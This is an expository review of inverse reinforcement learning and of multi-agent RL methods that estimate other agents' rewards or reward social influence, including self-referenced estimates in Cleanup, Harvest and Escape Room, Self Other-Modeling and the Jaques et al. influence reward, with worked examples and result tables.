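Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for a reward function that explains an agent's behaviour, whereas reinforcement learning finds a policy for a given reward function. This is difficult because many reward functions explain the same behaviour. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces this point back to a 1998 paper by Stuart Russell. For example, if an agent gets the same reward whatever it does, every action is optimal, so a constant reward function fits any behaviour.

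Ruling out constant functions doesn't solve the problem. Suppose an agent can stay where it is or walk between a river and an orchard, and its discount factor γ is 0.9. Here are two reward functions it might have:

| Step | Reward function A | Reward function B |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at the river | 0 | 0 |
| Walk from the river to the orchard | 1 | 10 |
| Stay in the orchard | 1 | 0 |
| Walk from the orchard to the river | 0 | −10 |

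With either function, the best policy is to walk to the orchard and stay there. Waiting one extra step at the river lowers the agent's discounted return by 1 under both functions, and so does leaving the orchard and coming straight back. An observer couldn't tell the functions apart even if the agent sometimes made mistakes and made worse ones less often.

Function B is A with potential shaping, which assigns each place a number Φ, here 10 for the orchard and 0 for the river, and adds γΦ(next place) − Φ(current place) to the reward for every step. Over a whole path, these additions cancel out except for a term that depends on the starting place, so they can't change which policy is best. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) identifies every change to a reward function that leaves the optimal policies the same.

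As long as the environment stays the same, A and B predict the agent's behaviour equally well. But while the agent stays in the orchard, it receives 1 per step under A and nothing under B. An inequity-averse neighbour would soon judge the agent to be well off if it had inferred A, but would think the agent was currently receiving no reward if it had inferred B. IRL can therefore be good enough for predicting another agent's behaviour without being good enough for comparing rewards.

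Cao and colleagues describe the whole set of possible answers for an agent that tries every action but chooses better ones more often. If π(a|s) is the probability that it takes action a in situation s, its reward function must have the form

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

Here λ sets how random the agent's choices are, s′ is the next situation, and E[v(s′)] is the average of v over the possible next situations. v can be any function. In the example, a reward function consists of four numbers, one for each action in each place. The policy supplies only two, the probability of staying in each place, which leaves two numbers free. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this kind of result to continuous situations and actions.

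Cao and colleagues prove that an observer can recover an agent's reward function up to a constant by watching the agent under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments. This assumes that the observer knows the randomness parameter λ, because doubling both λ and the rewards leaves the agent's behavior unchanged. The unknown constant still matters to an inequity-averse agent, because adding 1 to another agent's reward at every step makes that agent seem better off.

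We can infer even less about an agent's rewards from optimal behaviour. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, in all but the simplest environments, two reward functions can have the same optimal policies but rank other policies differently. So we can't tell from an agent's optimal behaviour which of two worse options it would prefer.

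### What changes with several agents

In a game, an agent's best action depends on what the others do, so researchers usually assume that the agents they observe have reached a Nash equilibrium. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2024) shows that a single equilibrium reveals little about the agents' rewards. If two agents both hunt stag, for example, an observer learns only that neither would gain by switching to hare alone. Each agent's payoffs when its partner hunts hare could be anything. Hunting stag could be the better choice whatever the partner does, or the game could have additional equilibria in which one agent hunts stag and the other hunts hare.

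The same problem makes it hard to interpret a failure to cooperate. Suppose two agents choose the second of two actions in every round. An observer can't tell from this behaviour whether they are hunting hare in a Stag Hunt or defecting in a prisoner's dilemma, because both outcomes are equilibria. The difference matters because a lone prosocial agent can do some good in the Stag Hunt, but a selfish partner will exploit it in the prisoner's dilemma.

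Freihaut and Ramponi address this by assuming that agents also value some randomness in their choices. This gives the game a single equilibrium and makes every action occur sometimes. But *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026), which uses a similar assumption, finds that the true reward may still not be unique and instead recovers a set of plausible reward functions. According to *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (2026), most multi-agent methods avoid the ambiguity by using a rule or modelling assumption fixed in advance to choose one answer.

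Agents that are still learning aren't at an equilibrium, so an observer can infer the wrong rewards from their behaviour. In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, two independent learners start out cooperating half the time. Defecting earns 1.5 more per round at that point, but the agents haven't learned this yet. An observer who assumes that agents choose better actions more often would wrongly conclude that cooperating and defecting are worth the same to them. By the time the agents have learned the difference, the observer's earlier data are out of date.

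### Self Other-Modeling

An agent can narrow down the possible answers by assuming that the other agent is like itself. Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, developed this idea into a method called Self Other-Modeling (SOM). Each player has a hidden goal, such as a colour of coin to collect, and the rewards depend on these goals. An agent has one policy network, which takes in the agent's view of the game, its own goal and a guess at the other player's goal. During an episode, the agent does the following:

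1. It starts with a guess that treats every possible goal as equally likely.
2. It chooses an action using its own goal and its current best guess.
3. It observes the other player's action.
4. It runs a copy of its own network from the other player's position, with the guessed goal in place of its own.
5. It adjusts the guess, but not the network, to make the observed action more probable. In most experiments it makes ten such adjustments per step.

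At the end of the episode, the agent updates the network using only its own reward.

The method assumes that both players see the whole environment, that the agent knows the list of possible goals, and that the other player would act as the agent itself would with the same goal. When the agent runs the network in the other player's place, it also supplies its own true goal as the other player's guess, so it models a player who already knows that goal. Under these assumptions, the agent only has to choose the other player's goal from a short list, rather than find an unknown reward function.

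Raileanu and colleagues tested SOM in three two-player games. In the coin game, each player has one of three colours as its goal, and there are four coins of each colour. Both players get the same reward, which is calculated by squaring the number of coins collected in each colour, adding the squares for the two players' colours and subtracting the square for the unwanted colour. Collecting all 12 coins would earn 16 points, while collecting only the eight wanted ones would earn 32, so each player benefits from finding out which colour its partner wants.

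SOM agents collected significantly more coins in their partner's colour than in the unwanted one. Agents that didn't explicitly estimate their partner's goal collected about the same number of each, even when they had learned to predict their partner's next action with about 50 per cent accuracy. So an agent can predict another's actions fairly well without learning what the other wants. This also applies to the MOA, which predicts actions and doesn't infer goals.

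In the recipe game, two players compete for items, and only one can complete its recipe. SOM agents won about 75 to 80 per cent of games against agents that didn't infer goals, but lost by a large margin to agents that knew their opponent's true goal. In the door game, one player has to hold down a switch while the other walks through the matching door. SOM did only slightly better than the strongest alternative, partly because an agent has to learn both roles before its own policy is a useful model of its partner.

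Across the games, SOM agents guessed the right goal and kept that guess until the end in roughly 60 to 80 per cent of episodes. In the coin and recipe games, 80 per cent of these correct guesses came within the first five steps.

The players share a reward in the coin and door games and compete in the recipe game, where SOM agents use the inferred goal to beat their opponent. None of these games is a social dilemma, so the experiments show that inferred goals can improve prediction and planning, but not that inferred goals make selfish agents cooperate.

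### Inferring intentions without a list of goals

Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that SOM is limited by its need for a list of possible goals. Their method, MIX, uses four networks to summarise an agent's experience so far. The networks are trained so that one summary helps predict the opponents' actions, another the opponents' observations, another future states, and the last the agent's own future rewards. MIX learns how much weight to give each summary and passes the combination to the agent's policy.

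MIX matched or outperformed the other methods in most tests across simplified poker, a predator–prey game, a food-collecting game and simulated football. The future-reward network influenced the combined summary most in two of these four environments. In the three environments with distinct opponents, a simple classifier could also identify the opponent from that network's output with accuracy well above chance.

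These are the agent's own rewards, so MIX captures how an opponent affects the agent, not how well the opponent is doing. A prosocial or inequity-averse agent therefore couldn't use it in place of the opponent's reward. MIX also requires the opponents' observations and actions during training, and the opponents in the experiments followed fixed policies.

### Estimating another agent's reward from one's own

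A social preference needs a number for how well another agent is doing, but it doesn't need to know why the agent acted as it did. Mohamed and colleagues' method provides such a number, called a self-referenced estimate, in four steps:

1. During training, agent i receives the observations and actions of every agent, but only its own rewards.
2. It trains a model fᵢ(o, a, o′) to predict its own reward from an observation o, an action a and the next observation o′.
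3. It applies this model to what agent j experienced: r̂ᵢⱼ = fᵢ(oⱼ, aⱼ, oⱼ′). This is the reward it would expect in j's place.
4. It adds these estimates to a smoothed trace for agent j, and uses the traces in a social preference.

Each observation is centred on the agent it belongs to, so the model receives similar input whether agent i or agent j eats an apple. An agent that only cleans might stop seeing examples of eaten apples, so each agent also stores up to 2,048 of its own rewarded steps and keeps training on them.

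The method doesn't assume that other agents are optimal. It estimates the same reward whether another agent eats an apple by accident or on purpose. It also avoids the ambiguity of IRL, because the agent's own rewards fix the scale and the zero point. But it has to assume that all agents get the same rewards for the same events.

An agent also can't gain by under-reporting its rewards, since no agent reports them. But the others still need its observations and actions for training. Agents with different owners would have to share these or collect them in some other way.

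### Two places for the estimate to enter learning

Mohamed and colleagues tested three social preferences: prosocial, value-orientation and inequity aversion. The prosocial preference adds a weighted average of the other agents' traces. The value-orientation preference uses an angle to set the weights on the agent's own trace and the others' average.

The agent adds the social term to its reward at each step, and the learning algorithm treats the total like any other reward. A poor estimate of the social term therefore affects both the policy and the critic, the network that predicts the agent's future return.

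Traces undervalue an agent that has just cleaned the river, so this version has an optional look-ahead that adds the future reward agent i's critic predicts from agent j's position.

**In the policy update.** PPO makes an action more likely if things went better afterwards than the critic expected, and less likely if they went worse. Here the agent leaves its reward and critic unchanged but also scores what happened to the others:

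δᵢⱼ = r̂ᵢⱼ + γVᵢ(oⱼ′) − Vᵢ(oⱼ)

Vᵢ is agent i's own critic, applied to agent j's observations. The score is positive if j's situation turned out better than the critic predicted. With the prosocial preference, agent i combines these scores over later steps for each of the other agents. It then adds a weighted average of the results to the score for its own action. If agent i eats the last apples in a patch, its critic assigns lower values to the other agents' positions, so their scores fall and that action gets less credit.

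Inequity aversion works much better in the reward than in the policy update. In the reward, it reduces the agent's return when the agent is ahead, so the agent can learn to avoid getting ahead. In the policy update, being ahead only shifts weight from the agent's own score to the others' scores, without penalising the lead itself.

### The experiments and Escape Room

The experiments used independent PPO learners with no shared networks. Mohamed and colleagues chose each method's settings using three training runs, then trained it from scratch in eight new runs. In the main experiments, every agent saw the whole map and lacked only the other agents' rewards. The true-reward agents used the same preferences and always applied them in the reward.

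In Escape Room, each of five agents can stay, pull a lever or stand at a door. An agent that pulls the lever gets a reward of −1. If at least three agents pull it in the same step, every agent at the door gets 10. The highest possible total is 2 × 10 − 3 = 17, with three agents at the lever and two at the door.

If two agents are already pulling and two are waiting at the door, the fifth agent loses 1 by pulling too, but raises the average reward of the other four by 5, because two of them gain 10 each. Ignoring later steps, a prosocial agent should pull if it gives the others' average a weight above 0.2. Agents that learned only from their own reward ended up with a total reward of about zero.

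| Preference | True rewards | Estimates in the reward, no look-ahead | Estimates in the policy update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial | 17.0 | 0.0 | 15.7 |
| Value orientation | 14.9 | 0.0 | 4.7 |
| Inequity aversion | 17.0 | 17.0 | 0.0 |

The zeros in the middle column show a weakness of learning from one's own experience. An agent that has never reached the open door has never received the reward of 10, so its model can't infer that reward when another agent receives it. Adding the look-ahead lets learning start, and the value-orientation agents then reach about half the optimum.

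Mohamed and colleagues also tested groups of two to twelve agents. At every size, at least one of 16 variants reached the optimum without the agents seeing each other's rewards. But with five or more agents, only two or three of the 16 got within 10 per cent of it, so success depends on finding the right combination.

In every successful group, the same three agents took the loss for the lever in each episode while the other two escaped. To spread the loss, Mohamed and colleagues gave each agent a running record of everyone's estimated returns from past episodes and reduced its gains if it had been ahead of the others. These inequity-averse agents shared the lever role in all eight runs. The poorest agent earned 1.3 per episode on average instead of losing 1, but the group's total fell from 17 to 13.1.

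Better access to rewards probably wouldn't recover the difference. In a smaller test with prosocial agents, replacing the estimated records with one shared record of true returns changed the total only from 13.52 to 13.49. The agents seem to lose reward because they don't coordinate. If each of five agents pulls independently with probability 0.35, exactly three will pull 18 per cent of the time, which matches the rate observed on the first step of an episode.

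### Sharing the work in Cleanup

The table shows the results for five agents in Cleanup. Nash welfare is roughly the geometric mean of the agents' returns, so it is low if any agent gets almost nothing.

| Agents | Collective return | Nash welfare | Poorest agent's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward only | 248 | 37 | 5 |
| Prosocial, true rewards | 1,530 | 70 | 0 |
| Prosocial, estimates in the reward | 1,512 | 85 | 0 |
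| Prosocial, estimates in the policy update | 1,286 | 214 | 83 |
| Value orientation, true rewards | 1,405 | 65 | 5 |
| Value orientation, estimates in the policy update | 1,205 | 210 | 84 |
| Inequity-averse, true rewards | 964 | 178 | 96 |
| Inequity-averse, estimates in the reward with look-ahead | 1,353 | 270 | 252 |

The prosocial agents with true rewards collected 1,530 apples, but the poorest agent got none. The two poorest agents did 96 per cent of the cleaning, while the richest ate a third of the apples and cleaned almost nothing. The inequity-averse agents with estimated rewards and the look-ahead collected about 12 per cent fewer apples, and each ate about a fifth of them. They shared the cleaning less evenly than the apples. The two lowest earners did 51 per cent of it, whereas an equal share for two agents would be 40 per cent.

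The difference between the poorest agents, 252 against 0, is large and consistent. The 12 per cent gap in total return is less certain because the 95 per cent interval for the prosocial agents runs from about 1,240 to 1,820.

These two groups differ in their preferences and look-ahead, as well as in how they get reward information. The two prosocial groups with the social term in the reward make a cleaner comparison because they differ only in the source of the rewards and a short warm-up for the reward model. Replacing true rewards with estimates made almost no difference to the total (the two totals are 1,530 and 1,512) and didn't make the outcome fairer, since the poorest agent gets nothing in either group.

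The inequity-averse agents did better with estimated rewards than with true ones, but only the agents with estimates had the look-ahead in this comparison. Adding the look-ahead roughly doubled their total, so it could account for much of the gain. It might also have helped agents with true rewards.

Equal sharing also reduced the group's total much more with seven agents than with three. With three, inequity-averse agents earned 820 using true rewards and 664 using estimates and the look-ahead. With seven, the most productive prosocial group using true rewards collected 2,609 apples, but two of its agents got nothing. The inequity-averse agents using estimates and the look-ahead collected 1,006, and their poorest agent earned 100.

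### Where true rewards win

In Harvest, agents with true rewards collected the most apples. The table shows results for seven agents. The last column gives the average step at which they ate an apple, and a higher number means more restraint.

| Agents | Collective return | Nash welfare | Poorest agent's return | Average step when eating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward only | 211 | 30 | 28 | 46 |
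| Prosocial, true rewards | 657 | 6 | 1 | 195 |
| Value orientation, true rewards | 744 | 27 | 3 | 349 |
| Prosocial, estimates in the policy update | 416 | 36 | 9 | 195 |
| Inequity-averse, estimates in the reward with look-ahead | 271 | 15 | 0 | 77 |
| Own reward, rescaled | 302 | 42 | 31 | 108 |

The prosocial agents that used estimated rewards in the policy update earned almost twice as much as agents that learned only from their own reward. They waited as long to eat as the prosocial agents with true rewards, but collected about a third less. The shortfall may come from the reward model, which in this game relies on image features that weren't trained to recognise rewards. The penalty of 50 for a beam hit also dominates what the model learns.

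True rewards didn't make most agents better off. In the prosocial group, one agent took about 560 of the 657 apples, and Nash welfare was lower than among the selfish agents.

The last row is a control in which agents multiply their own reward by a constant and use no information about the others. This control had the highest Nash welfare and earned more in total than the inequity-averse agents with estimates, so a small improvement over ordinary selfish agents in this game is not evidence that a social preference worked. The prosocial agents earned 416 on average, clearly more than the control's 302, although the 95 per cent intervals overlap slightly.

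### When agents see only part of the map

Mohamed and colleagues then limited each agent's view to the 15-by-15 window around it, and retuned and retrained every method. In Cleanup, prosocial agents that used estimated rewards in the policy update still collected about 1,280 apples. Those with true rewards collected about 1,900, but the poorest agent got nothing. When the agents also had a memory of earlier steps, those with estimates collected 1,725 apples and those with true rewards collected 2,196, though the poorest agent in the true-reward group still got nothing.

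The inequity-averse agents that had shared so evenly now earned nothing in Cleanup unless they had a memory, and then only about 400. The reward estimates weren't the cause, since their correlation with the true rewards was still 0.98 to 0.99. Further tests with memoryless agents point to the look-ahead:

| Inequity-averse agents, partial view | Without look-ahead | With look-ahead |
|---|---|---|
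| Estimated rewards | 111 | 0 |
| True rewards | 573 | 0 |

The look-ahead depends on the critic's value estimate for the other agent's position. With a small window, that position may look unlike any the critic has learned to evaluate, so the agent reacts to inequality that doesn't exist.

In Harvest, prosocial agents that used estimated rewards in the policy update collected 646 apples without memory and 482 with it, compared with 187 for selfish agents without memory. Doubling the training time for agents with memory helped only the prosocial agents with true rewards, so their lead grew. In that setting, true rewards could also improve the result for the poorest agent.

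The partial view is less restrictive than it sounds, because during training agent i still receives agent j's own window, even when j is on the far side of the map. The experiment therefore tests whether an agent can judge a situation it has seen only through another agent's view, not whether it can estimate rewards from its own view alone.

### When agents value apples differently

In one Cleanup experiment, apples were worth 2 to two of the five agents and 1 to the others, so self-referenced estimates were wrong by design. An agent that valued apples at 1 estimated that the high-value agents also received 1 per apple, and a high-value agent estimated that everyone received 2.

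The poorest agent still did better with estimated rewards than with true ones. It earned 101 rather than 1 in the prosocial groups, 121 rather than 16 with value orientation, and 224 rather than 117 with inequity aversion. These comparisons used the settings chosen when all apples had the same value, so the runs also differed in where the estimate entered learning and in the look-ahead.

The errors had little visible effect because agents with true rewards didn't act on the difference either, whichever preference they had. The experiment therefore can't show whether self-referenced estimates would mislead agents that do act on such differences, like inequity-averse agents with a stronger penalty for being ahead.

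A difference in scale is also a mild violation of the method's assumption, because every agent still gets its reward from eating apples. If one agent were rewarded for cleaning instead, the others' models would assign its work a value of zero. It would seem to earn little however much it earned, and inequity-averse agents would leave apples for an agent that didn't want them. To correct this, an agent would have to infer the cleaner's reward from its repeated choice of the river over the orchard, which brings back the ambiguity of IRL. Mohamed and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, with an agent's own reward model as the starting guess, but they haven't tested this.

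## Rewarding agents for influencing what others do

The influence reward encourages an agent to take account of other agents without needing to see their rewards. Jaques and colleagues presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2019.

### How the influence reward works

Each agent learns from a weighted sum of two rewards:

r = αe + βc

Here e is the agent's ordinary reward from the environment, c is the influence reward, and α and β are their weights. The influence reward depends on a counterfactual question: how would agent j's behaviour have changed if agent k had acted differently in the same situation? The calculation for agent k goes as follows:

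1. Take the probability of each of j's actions, given what k actually did. This is j's conditional policy, p(aⱼ | aₖ, sⱼ), where sⱼ is what j observes.
2. Replace k's action with the other actions it could have taken, and work out j's action probabilities in each case.
3. Average the results, giving each of k's actions a weight equal to its probability. This is j's marginal policy, p(aⱼ | sⱼ), which describes how j would act if it took no account of k.
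4. Measure the difference between the conditional and marginal policies.
5. Repeat for every other agent and add up the differences.

Step 4 uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two sets of probabilities P and Q, it is the sum of P(a) × ln(P(a)/Q(a)) over all actions a. It is zero if P and Q are the same and grows as they move apart. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The whole reward is

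cₖ = Σⱼ D_KL[ p(aⱼ | aₖ, sⱼ) ‖ p(aⱼ | sⱼ) ]

Suppose agent k can move or stay, and agent j can go right or left. If k moves, j goes right with probability 0.9, and if k stays, j goes right with probability 0.1. The table shows how k's reward depends on how often it moves.

| How often k moves | j's marginal probability of going right | Reward for moving | Reward for staying | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
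| 50% | 0.50 | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.368 |
| 90% | 0.82 | 0.025 | 1.238 | 0.146 |
| 100% | 0.90 | 0 | never stays | 0 |

In the first row, moving earns 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.368 nats. In the second, k usually moves, so j's marginal policy is close to how j acts when k moves. Moving therefore earns almost nothing, while staying earns a lot because it leads j to do something unusual. If k always takes the same action, it gets no influence reward, even if j's behaviour depends completely on that action.

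The last column is the mutual information between the two agents' actions, which measures how much knowing one agent's action helps predict the other's. Jaques and colleagues prove that the influence reward equals this quantity on average. They reward each action separately so that an agent can more easily learn which of its actions had an effect. They also tried other measures of the difference between the two policies and found that the choice mattered little.

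*Miss Tools and Mr Fruit* (Bouchacourt and Baroni, 2019) discusses problems with using mutual information to detect influence. Its own measure also uses a KL divergence, but gives equal weight to every message an agent might have sent instead. In the example, it would give 0.368 for either action, however often k moves. It is a better measure of how strongly j responds to k, but the paper uses it to analyse trained agents, not to reward them.

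### The basic version

In the basic version, the training procedure uses j's policy directly to compute how j would have responded to each action k could have taken. Influence takes place within a single time step, so the influencers must act first and the other agents must see those actions before choosing their own. Each agent is therefore either an influencer or open to influence, but not both. In groups of five, the best results came with one influencer in Cleanup and three in Harvest.

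Agents might do better simply because they can see each other's actions. To test this, Jaques and colleagues trained agents that saw the others' actions, even those outside their field of view, but got no influence reward. These agents did better than ordinary A3C agents, but the influence agents eventually earned a significantly higher collective return in both games. In Harvest, only the influence agents learned to any reasonable degree.

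In the best Cleanup setting, the influenced agents also received the influence reward, so they had an extra reason to respond to the influencer. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well the method would have worked if only the influencer had been rewarded.

Jaques and colleagues looked at some high-scoring runs to see how the agents gained influence. In one Cleanup run, the influencer moved only when it was going to get an apple, while the other agents wandered around as they waited for apples to grow. An agent that couldn't see the orchard could therefore tell from the influencer's movement that an apple had appeared, and an agent cleaning the river could tell that there were no apples yet when the influencer didn't head for the orchard. Jaques and colleagues compare this to the waggle dance bees use to tell each other where food is. They saw a similar effect in Harvest.

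This behaviour fits the formula, which weights k's possible actions by their probability given what j can see. An influencer that always walks towards visible apples is predictable to an agent that can also see them, but not to one that can't. Its movements can therefore give the second agent useful information and earn an influence reward. This signalling doesn't remove the incentive to let someone else clean. The examples also come from a few runs the researchers selected, so signalling may not explain the higher scores in general.

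They also built a simple test in which one agent is trapped in a box. A second agent can open the box or eat apples, which never run out. After training, an ordinary A3C agent never opened the box. An agent with the influence reward opened it in 88 per cent of episodes, usually within the first few steps, and its influence reward rose sharply when it did.

The test confirms that the reward can lead an agent to help another agent without gaining any apples itself. But the helper gives up very little here, since the freed agent doesn't reduce the supply of apples. Opening the box was also the most obvious way to affect the other agent's behaviour, and it happened to be helpful.

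### Rewarding influential messages

In the communication version, each agent also sends a symbol at every step, and all the others receive it at the next step. The symbols have no built-in meaning, and agents aren't penalized for sending them. Earlier studies found that self-interested agents generally don't learn to use such a channel.

Each agent has one policy for acting and another for choosing symbols. The acting policy learns only from the environmental reward, while the message policy also learns from the influence reward:

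cₖ = Σⱼ D_KL[ p(aⱼ | mₖ, sⱼ) ‖ p(aⱼ | sⱼ) ]

Here mₖ is the symbol that k sent at the previous step. This version still needs centralised training, because the calculation uses j's policy to work out how j would have responded to other symbols.

The comparison agents had the same channel and network, but their message policy was trained only on the environmental reward. The influence agents learned faster and had a significantly higher collective return for most of training in both games. In Cleanup, the best setting gave the environmental reward no weight in training the message policy, so agents learned what to send only from its effect on others.

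Jaques and colleagues found that influence agents were more consistent than the comparison agents in sending the same symbol when taking the same action. One influence agent's symbol was also related to another's next action, but only when influence was at or above its average, while the comparison agents showed almost no such relationship. An agent's influence exceeded its average in fewer than 10 per cent of steps, so listeners seem to have ignored most messages and responded to a few.

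### Predicting influence with a model of other agents

In the MOA version, an agent uses its own predictions of j's actions in place of j's true policy. The MOA network learns by comparing its predictions with what the other agents do. The agent then runs the network for the action it took and for the actions it could have taken.

This version measures the effect of k's action on what j does at the next step. No agent has to act first, so every agent can be an influencer. Prediction is harder, though, because the network has to predict how the environment will change and how j will react.

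A model that learns from observation could treat coincidence as influence. Two agents might both head for the orchard, for example, because both have seen an apple. Jaques and colleagues argue that k's action depends only on k's own view and memory. If the model accounts for these, any remaining variation in k's action is random, so a link between that variation and j's next action reflects an effect of k on j. This holds only if the model has learned to use k's view and memory properly.

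Errors in the model also affect the reward. If the model wrongly predicts that turning on the spot will make a neighbour change direction, the agent is rewarded for doing so until the model improves. To limit such errors, an agent receives the influence reward only for agents within its field of view, where its predictions are more accurate. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that this may encourage agents to stay close together, but consider it reasonable because people also like to be near others.

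The comparison agents trained the same network but didn't use it to calculate a reward. Learning to predict others can itself help an agent, since it encourages the agent to notice information about them. The comparison agents improved on ordinary A3C, but the influence agents had a consistently higher collective return.

The paper shows the results for the comparison agents only as learning curves. It gives these final collective returns for ordinary A3C and the three versions:

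| Agents | What the influence calculation needs | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A3C, no influence reward | Nothing | 89 | 485 |
| Basic influence | Others' policies and actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influential messages | Others' policies, and messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence with an MOA | Others' actions | 392 | 588 |

The MOA version did best of the three in Cleanup, where it also beat the inequity-averse benchmark. In Harvest it did worst of the three, beating ordinary A3C by only about 100, and did not beat the benchmark. Training the MOA helped even without the influence reward, so the reward probably accounts for only part of the gain over A3C.

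All these results use the best settings from a random search, with five training runs each. The search over shared settings, such as the learning rate, was the same for all methods, but the influence agents had additional settings to tune. Jaques and colleagues also plotted averages over the five best settings for each method, and the influence agents still did better.

### Why influence might lead to cooperation

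The influence reward doesn't include the group's welfare, so it isn't obvious why it should produce cooperation. Jaques and colleagues argue that agents must influence each other to coordinate, as when two agents move an object together and have to respond to each other. They also suggest that linking agents' actions makes learning less noisy. But both arguments apply to any coordinated behaviour, including behaviour that harms the group.

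The prisoner's dilemma from the earlier sections shows how influence could help and where it falls short. Suppose an agent's partner cooperates with probability 0.9 if the agent cooperated in the previous round, and with probability 0.1 if the agent defected. The influence figures are then the same as in the example above.

| Agent's behaviour | Payoff per round | Influence reward per round, before weighting |
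|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 2.70 | 0 |
| Always defects | 1.40 | 0 |
| Cooperates at random half the time | 2.25 | 0.368 |

A selfish agent does best by cooperating with a partner this responsive. An influence reward could therefore help indirectly, by leading agents to situations where others respond to them and their ordinary reward favours cooperation.

But the influence reward favours being unpredictable rather than cooperating. If its weight β is above about 1.22, cooperating at random earns more in total than always cooperating. The best weights in the MOA experiments were 0.62 in Cleanup and 2.52 in Harvest. The games have different payoffs, so we can't compare these numbers directly, but the influence reward isn't always minor. In Harvest, an influence of 0.368 nats on a single agent would add 0.93 to the reward, nearly as much as an apple.

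The reward also gives the partner no reason to become responsive, because only the influencing agent receives it.

The most serious problem, which Zhou and colleagues raised, is that the measure ignores whether a change is good or bad for anyone. Suppose j usually goes right to reach some apples when agent k opens a gate, and usually goes right to get away when k approaches with its fining beam. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 in both cases, k earns the same influence reward for helping j as for frightening it off. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) also criticizes the reward for ignoring whether influence benefits the influencer or its target.

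Jaques and colleagues concede that an agent may be able to influence another "in a non-cooperative way". They say that whether influence leads to cooperation may depend on the environment, the task and the balance between the two rewards. They found that cooperation did increase in two games where it is hard to achieve, so influence can help. But agents in both games can also influence each other by firing beams, and we can't tell from a higher collective return how they gained their influence.

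### Does the freedom to ignore messages solve the problem?

According to Jaques and colleagues, the communication version avoids harmful influence. A listener can ignore any message, and it learns how to act only from the environmental reward, so it will learn to respond to a message only if doing so increases that reward. A speaker therefore has to provide useful information to gain influence.

As support, they report that across 100 combinations of settings and random seeds for both games, agents that were more open to influence from messages tended to earn more reward themselves (the correlation was 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest). This is consistent with their argument, but it has other possible explanations. An agent that learns well may be better at both interpreting messages and collecting apples. A successful run also has more apples to send messages about.

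The argument is right that messages differ from physical actions. A beam can harm an agent that ignores it, but a symbol can't. Influential messages can still do harm in several ways.

**Information can help the listener but hurt the group.** In Harvest, an agent might tell another where to find the last apples in a patch. If the listener eats them, the speaker has gained influence, but the patch never recovers.

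**A message can be a threat.** If a symbol reliably means that the speaker is about to fire its beam, the listener avoids a loss of 50 by leaving. The message is true, but the listener would have been better off if the speaker had posed no threat.

A speaker could lie quite often and keep its influence. Jaques and colleagues argue that a speaker doesn't benefit from lying when agents interact repeatedly, because an unreliable speaker loses influence, though they accept that this may not hold in a single encounter. But a listener can benefit from messages that are only sometimes true. Suppose an apple is worth 1 and the time spent looking for it is worth 0.2. The listener gains by following a message that there is an apple to the north as long as more than 20 per cent of these messages are true.

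A speaker also needs a motive to lie. In the best Cleanup setting, the message policy was trained without environmental reward, so the speaker had no incentive to send other agents away from apples. In the best Harvest setting, this reward had a weight of 1, so a speaker could benefit if others went elsewhere.

Some methods also reward the listener for being influenced, which makes it less free to ignore a signal. *Wanting to be Understood* (2025) rewards agents both for influencing each other and for being open to influence, measured by how well one agent's actions predict what the other then observes and does. The best basic setting in Cleanup similarly rewarded the influenced agents. An agent with such a reward may respond to a signal even if the response doesn't help it in the environment, so its response is no longer evidence that the signal was useful.

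The argument is strongest when the agents share a reward, because information that helps the listener then helps the speaker too. Bouchacourt and Baroni studied a game in which one agent sees a fruit, the other sees two tools, and both get a reward if either picks the better tool. Among agents without memory, those that could exchange messages chose correctly in 96.9 per cent of games, compared with 84.8 per cent for those that couldn't. In 88 per cent of the games with messages, each agent influenced the other at least once. Comparing agents with and without messages gives more direct evidence that messages help than a correlation between influence and reward does, but this evidence doesn't cover cases where the agents' interests conflict.

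### Measuring whether influence is useful

Several later methods try to reward only useful influence. To do this, they need to measure whether a change in behavior is good, which usually means using other agents' rewards again.

In *Influence-Based Multi-Agent Exploration*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) compared rewarding an agent for influencing where another agent ends up (EITI) with rewarding it for influencing how much reward the other agent can expect (EDTI). Both methods are for teams with a common reward and help agents discover joint strategies they would rarely find by chance.

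In one of their tasks, two agents have to get through a door that stays open only while an agent stands on a switch. One agent stands on a switch to let the other through, and the second agent then uses a switch on the far side to let the first one through. EITI rewards an agent for standing on the switch because this changes where its partner can go. Both EITI and EDTI learned the task, but a version of Jaques and colleagues' influence reward with an added curiosity bonus did not learn it in the same training time. This may be because opening the door changes the result of the partner's next move even if the partner has not yet learned to choose a different move.

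EITI has the same weakness as the original influence reward in a task with three doors, only one of which leads to the room with the reward. After 7,400 updates, EITI still gave all three doors equal importance. EDTI compares the partner's expected return with the average return expected when the first agent's position and action are ignored. It learned to favour the door that led to the reward, but in the simpler task it learned more slowly than EITI because it also had to learn these expected returns. Zhou and colleagues adapted EDTI's measure for the Reciprocator.

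*Influence-Based Reinforcement Learning for Intrinsically-Motivated Agents* (Fayad and Ibrahim, 2021) rewards an agent for reducing the gap between its teammates' current value estimates and the targets those estimates are learning to match. Fayad and Ibrahim tested the method on a similar three-door task and on Push-Box, where two agents have to push a heavy box in the same direction at the same time.

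| Method | Push-Box, team score | Three doors, success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fayad and Ibrahim | 146.7 | 0.68 |
| EDTI | 135.8 | 0.34 |
| EITI | 75.1 | 0.46 |
| Jaques and colleagues' influence reward | 86.7 | 0.25 |

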